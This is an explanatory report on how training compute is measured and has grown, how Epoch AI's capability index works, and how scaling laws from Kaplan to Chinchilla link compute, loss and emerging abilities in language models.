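# Compute Scaling and AI Capability Growth to 2030: What Compute Explains, and What It Implies for Agents and Automation

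## What are training compute and AI capability, and how are they measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers have raised it severalfold a year for about a decade, and over the same period their models have gone from completing sentences to writing software and solving research problems in mathematics. Developers also found better algorithms, assembled better data and devised new ways of training. Any forecast to 2030 depends on how much compute and each of these other improvements contributed, because compute requires chips, electricity and money, and its growth could slow for reasons unrelated to research.

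Researchers disagree about how much of the growth in AI capability compute explains. Statistical studies of models released up to early 2025 attribute most of the gains among frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, to compute. AI developers' internal data from 2026 suggest that the gains came mainly from algorithms. Both kinds of evidence require measures of compute and capability. Compute is a physical quantity, though outsiders often have to estimate it. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to construct one.

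### From arithmetic to a trained model

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Large training runs use about 10^25 FLOP or more, a one followed by 25 zeros. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.)

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large dataset of text and code. The training program measures the error by comparing the predictions with the real text, then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The average error is called the pretraining loss.

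In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this stage to produce reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

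Inference means running a trained model. Every token the model generates uses compute, including the tokens it generates while reasoning, so a developer can get better answers with a larger training run or with longer reasoning at the time of use. Reinforcement learning (RL) also involves a lot of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

For pretraining, a short rule gives the compute:

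training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research organisation's database of AI models, explains why training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) that trains on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the same data twice doubles the figure.

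Many models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. If the model in the example used 10 billion of its 100 billion parameters on each token, its training would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much.

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

Anyone can apply the rule when a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens. Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. That share is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

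A version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, illustrates the calculation. Its developer reported that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that Epoch AI assumed. Multiplying the 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, the chip's speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The number format and the utilisation are well-informed guesses.

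Researchers can also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. They fit a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then use it to find the compute that matches the model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because they already assume a relationship. They therefore can't be used as evidence of what compute explains.

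The errors can be very large. Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% confidence interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and about 31 for "speculative" ones. It gives GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP has an interval from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a nearly thousandfold range. Independent errors partly cancel over many models and years, so a long-run trend can be fairly reliable even when individual estimates are not. A comparison of two models is much less reliable. Averaging also doesn't help if outsiders make the same mistake about every secretive developer, such as overestimating the size of all their models.

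### Why single benchmarks saturate

Researchers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of capability, because models well below that range all score near 0% and models well above it all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues, in the paper behind the index described below, note that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor, GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

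Models improve so fast that a benchmark can distinguish between them only for a short time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some sooner. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% that June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, reports a score of 98%, so an even better model could gain at most two points, however large the real improvement.

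### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way round this, and Epoch AI applies it in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which governs how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

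score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below, which traces an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

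A fitting program searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. Benchmarks need to have some models in common, but no model has to be tested on all of them. If one model has been tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium and a hard one, the shared benchmark lets the program place both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which scores are informative.

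Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. A gap of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The fit uses no information about release dates or compute, so the index can be used to test how far compute explains capability without assuming a link between them.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
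|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

These scores come from Epoch AI, which estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The two periods overlap because developers kept releasing non-reasoning models into 2025, so the comparison is between kinds of model as much as between periods. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже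 самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Scores have risen further since the summer. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, tying with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI then reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 11 newsletter, up from the previous high of 169. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 would have led to a score of only about 167 by that date. One model above this trend does not establish a faster rate, but it is a reason to watch the next few.

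To make the points easier to interpret, researchers compare them with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly double the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

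### What the index leaves out

A single capability score doesn't show how a model's skills differ across tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. Scores also vary with the test conditions, including how much inference compute a model may use, so a higher score can reflect longer reasoning as well as better training. The index doesn't measure speed or price. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

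A larger gap is work that is hard to grade. Benchmark designers favour tasks with answers that a program can check, but much professional work has no such answers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built to resemble paid work and found that even their tasks were well-defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such tests to go along with practical usefulness, but a high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

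Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they expect of human colleagues. The leading models averaged 65%. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. The sample is small and comes from one unusual employer, but a gap that large between models with nearly equal ECI scores suggests that the index misses something employers would care about. Growth in the ECI should therefore not be read as equal growth in the ability to do a job.

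### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A measure of capability makes it possible to quantify algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less training compute. For example, if a developer reaches an ECI of 150 with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a year later uses cleaner data and a better training method to reach 150 again with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

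Suppose the developer then applies the improved recipe to a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the original compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date, here the date of the first model. The new run's effective compute is 3 × 1.2 × 10^25 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old recipe. This is a sixfold increase, with a factor of 2 from training compute and a factor of 3 from algorithms. Because the factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. Compute accounts for log 2 / log 6, or about 39%, and algorithms account for the remaining 61%.

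Some gains that look algorithmic depend on compute that is not counted in the final training run. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's training compute excludes the compute used for the larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason.

The calculation also assumes that the better recipe cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. An improvement might instead be scale-dependent, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. It might save little in a run of 10^21 FLOP and a great deal in one of 10^25. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but had too little data to test it in detail. If many improvements are scale-dependent, the 39% in the example understates compute's contribution, because a developer without the larger run would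 not have seen the full threefold gain.

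## How fast has training compute grown, and what drove the growth?

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Most of the growth came from higher spending, as developers used more chips and ran them for longer. The rest came from better chips.

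### Estimates of the growth rate

An influential early estimate, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), was more than twice as high. It calculated that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) warned that experiments would quickly become unaffordable if they kept growing at this rate.

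Training compute did not keep growing at the pace OpenAI found. OpenAI had data on only about 15 systems, and AlphaGo Zero, near the end of the series, used far more compute than most systems of its time. By rough estimates, GPT-4, released more than five years after AlphaGo Zero, used only ten to twenty times as much compute, whereas OpenAI's trend would have led to several hundred thousand times as much.

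Epoch AI found in 2022 that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It repeated the analysis in 2024 and recommended a figure of four to five times a year. It found about that rate among all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies. The newest figure of fivefold a year covers only language models since 2020, and its interval includes the older estimates, so it isn't clear evidence of an acceleration. The difference still matters for forecasts, because over five years compute would grow about 1,000-fold at 4× a year and about 3,100-fold at 5×.

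In these studies, a frontier model is one whose training compute was among the largest at its release, usually in the top five or ten. These models are not necessarily among the most capable, and after 2023 they often weren't.

### Spending, chips and time

The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth of about 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 76% of the implied growth and cheaper computation for 24%.

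The chip figure covers a short and uneven period. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated the improvement at 1.35-fold a year, which would lower the product to 4.7.

Older estimates of cost growth are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Amortised cost includes only the share of the chips' working life that a run uses. Even with chips improving 1.35-fold a year, that cost growth would increase compute only about 3.2-fold a year. Costs have probably risen faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2016, though differences between the samples may also explain some of the gap.

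Compute can also be broken down into the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI estimated how fast each had grown since 2018. The last column shows each factor's share of the growth, calculated from the logarithms of the median rates.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
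| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.17-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The gap arises because developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the length of training for others, so each rate describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI kept only models with all three values and multiplied them model by model, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. Developers may also have made better use of their chips. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI considered the sample too small to include.

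Developers pay for extra chips and extra hours, so the first breakdown counts both as spending. Together they account for about 73% of the growth in the physical breakdown, close to the 76% attributed to spending in the first. The match is partly luck, because the two calculations cover different years and chip prices change. Still, both indicate that a slowdown in spending would affect training compute more than a slowdown in chip design would.

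Longer training runs are the component of growth with the clearest limit. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 large language models released since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months.

### Final runs, research and serving

All of these rates describe the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. A developer's research and development (R&D) compute is much larger because it also includes experiments to test new methods, synthetic training data generation, failed attempts and unreleased models. Serving compute, the inference compute used to answer customers' requests, is separate from both.

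The most complete breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Only around $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models. Those runs made up about 7% of the total, other R&D about two-thirds, and inference about a quarter.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably accounted for most of the money spent on final runs. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Near the middle of those ranges, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $370 million. The company-wide figures are also uncertain, because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections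 for the last quarter, and because they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took R&D compute spending from the companies' stock-market filings and estimated the cost of final runs from their published models. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Developers behind the frontier might be expected to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that already work and so need fewer experiments. Only MiniMax's share fits that idea, and it depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

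These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ somewhat. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they tend to perform fewer operations per dollar. Even so, most R&D compute appears to go into work that isn't counted in any released model's training compute, including the search for better algorithms.

More recent figures from Anthropic separate research from serving, but don't isolate final training runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, and training, research and internal use took at least 66%. A year earlier, the shares were at most 44% and at least 52%. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff running Claude, so the larger category is not purely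 research. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so the low share for serving doesn't reflect a lack of demand.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half R&D and half inference, after R&D took nearly three-quarters of its spending in 2024. So no standard ratio would let an outsider infer one kind of compute from another.

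Company-wide compute has grown almost as fast as the largest training runs. OpenAI's total capacity rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. According to November 2026 summaries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capacity grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more computation every year.

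### Did single runs stop growing after GPT-4.5?

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough, according to Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The cluster of 65,000 chips in the cost example would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, with each chip running at 35% of an H100's peak speed. The ends of Epoch AI's ranges, with utilisation between 30% and 50%, give about 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

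GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute. Until then, each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times more than the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025).

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to post-training, the stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training so much more productive that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. If a model once took 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 of post-training, the same performance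 would now take 10 and 1, reducing the total from 101 units to 11.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have required more experiments, training tasks and time than the company had. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, especially in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Outsiders reconstructed this account, though it fits the timing and the products OpenAI released.

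Other developers had also held back on training compute. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by about 56. In a correction quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The largest runs kept growing over this period, but they did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. The fivefold trend therefore overstates how much training compute grew for the most capable models of those years.

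Research budgets kept rising in the meantime. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI also predicted that single training runs would start growing again. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget, and further increases would then require much larger runs. The figures available for 2026 support this prediction. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times estimates of 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra. If the second estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra used several times more compute than GPT-4.5. The two estimates also imply growth of about ninefold a year, but GPT-1 was far smaller than the largest systems of its time,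 so that rate is a poor measure of growth at the frontier.

A better comparison is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI listed it in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released more than a year after Grok 4, would have used only about twice as much compute, while the long-run trend would have produced a more than fivefold increase over that time. Growth in the largest known runs seems to have resumed at OpenAI but slowed across the industry. The evidence is thin because developers disclose little. Josh You cautions in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the fivefold trend depends mostly on older models.

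The training compute of Anthropic's largest runs is even harder to estimate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in 2026, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. He took this as a sign that the model was about five times larger and that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. A high price can also reflect strong demand or a wider profit margin. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Mythos could still have used more, since the disclosure doesn't cover every model.

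## Why does more training compute make a model more capable?

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. Both changes lower the pretraining loss, or average prediction error, predictably enough that researchers can estimate the loss of a large run from much smaller ones. A model with lower loss usually does better on other tasks too, because good prediction often takes knowledge or skill. For example, to reliably predict the last line of a worked calculation, a model has to be able to do the calculation. But nobody has found a comparably reliable way to predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

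### Scaling laws from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from OpenAI models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law in each of the three quantities, meaning that for each quantity, every doubling reduced loss by a constant percentage. Doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5% when data was plentiful, and using ten times the compute efficiently reduced it by about 11%. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details such as a network's depth and width made little difference.

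Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much data. Many developers favoured larger models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

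*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that trained more than 400 models, found that developers should instead increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model measured partway through that schedule does worse than one whose full schedule fits the shorter run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model, which biased their comparison of size with data. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

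To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The two models also differed slightly in their training method and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the balance of size and data may not explain the whole gap.

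### How loss falls with compute

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their experiments in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fitted to their results. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. If a developer increases only the model's size, the data penalty stays the same and soon makes up most of the reducible loss.

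The best balance follows from the compute rule C = 6ND. With compute fixed, raising N by 1% means lowering D by about 1%. The size penalty then falls by about α percent of its value, while the data penalty rises by about β percent. At the best split these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio at every scale. Combining this condition with the compute rule shows how quickly size and data should grow:

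N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Since the size penalty falls as N^(−α), it falls with compute as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty falls at the same rate, so

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the combined exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, a reduction of about 30%.

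The published constants contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which a lead Chinchilla author confirmed, and that rounding had made the published values less accurate. The refit gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and raised E from 1.69 to 1.82. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

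The correction mattered more for the balance between model size and data. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and the team's other two methods also gave about 20. The refit gives about 20 as well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with scale because α and β are nearly equal.

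The refitted formula also shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

By this formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. This saving counts as algorithmic progress, even though it requires no new kind of model.

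Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some models on far more data per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. In exchange, they accept a somewhat higher loss for a given amount of training compute.

### Why steady gains need exponential growth in compute

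Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss. If a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds another every year, the first addition cuts reducible loss by 10–12%, depending on which version of the exponents applies. The ninth cuts what remains by less than 2%. To keep the percentage constant, the developer has to grow compute exponentially, multiplying it by the same factor each year.

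If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms stay the same, reducible loss falls by 22–25% a year. Halving it requires 49 to 91 times as much compute. At that growth rate, this takes about two and a half years, or less if algorithms improve.

Total loss falls by a much smaller percentage than reducible loss. A balanced run with ten times Chinchilla's compute would have a predicted loss of 1.92, less than 3% below Chinchilla's 1.97. Such a small difference can still matter a great deal, since Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.03 in predicted loss but by 7.6 points on MMLU.

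Forecasters who extend these curves rely on a pattern that nobody fully understands. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a simple power law implies. The formula also covers only pretraining on fresh data.

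### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company uses the term log-perplexity, which is another name for the same average error, and measures it on data held out from training. Pachocki linked several levels to new abilities:

| Log-perplexity | Model | New ability |
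|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | An unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

If the logarithms are natural, as they usually are, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. These losses are far below Chinchilla's because OpenAI measures them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

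Pachocki acknowledged that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be. The series therefore records which abilities came with each improvement, and OpenAI had no formula for predicting them from the loss.

The series may not measure general capability well, because it tests models on a codebase. OpenAI concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Later models could have a milder version of this problem, because adding more code to the training data would probably improve a model's loss on a codebase more than its general abilities.

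In a post on the series, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raised another concern, that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each one harder to predict, so an uncorrected series could hide some of the improvement after GPT-4. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

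Pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet GPT-5.2 Pro scores 29 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of that gain must have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without improving its pretraining loss. Even a perfectly measured loss series would therefore not have shown most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Loss then fell steeply in 2026, a fall that OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

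Companies can compare their models' losses only under special conditions. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower loss, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a loss of 0.67. A model that is right 70% of the time but always 95% confident has a loss of 0.93, because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss.

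OpenAI's models changed in many ways at once, so the series can't establish that lower loss caused the new abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same dataset, tokenizer and basic design, varying only the model size and the amount of data. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Within a single training recipe, then, loss captures most of the capability gained from extra pretraining compute. Du and colleagues caution that losses aren't comparable between recipes, because loss also depends on the tokenizer and the training data.

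### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

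Wei and colleagues' most striking example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model performed at chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance, so more scale was enough. Wei and colleagues also noted that better data could lower the scale at which such abilities appear.

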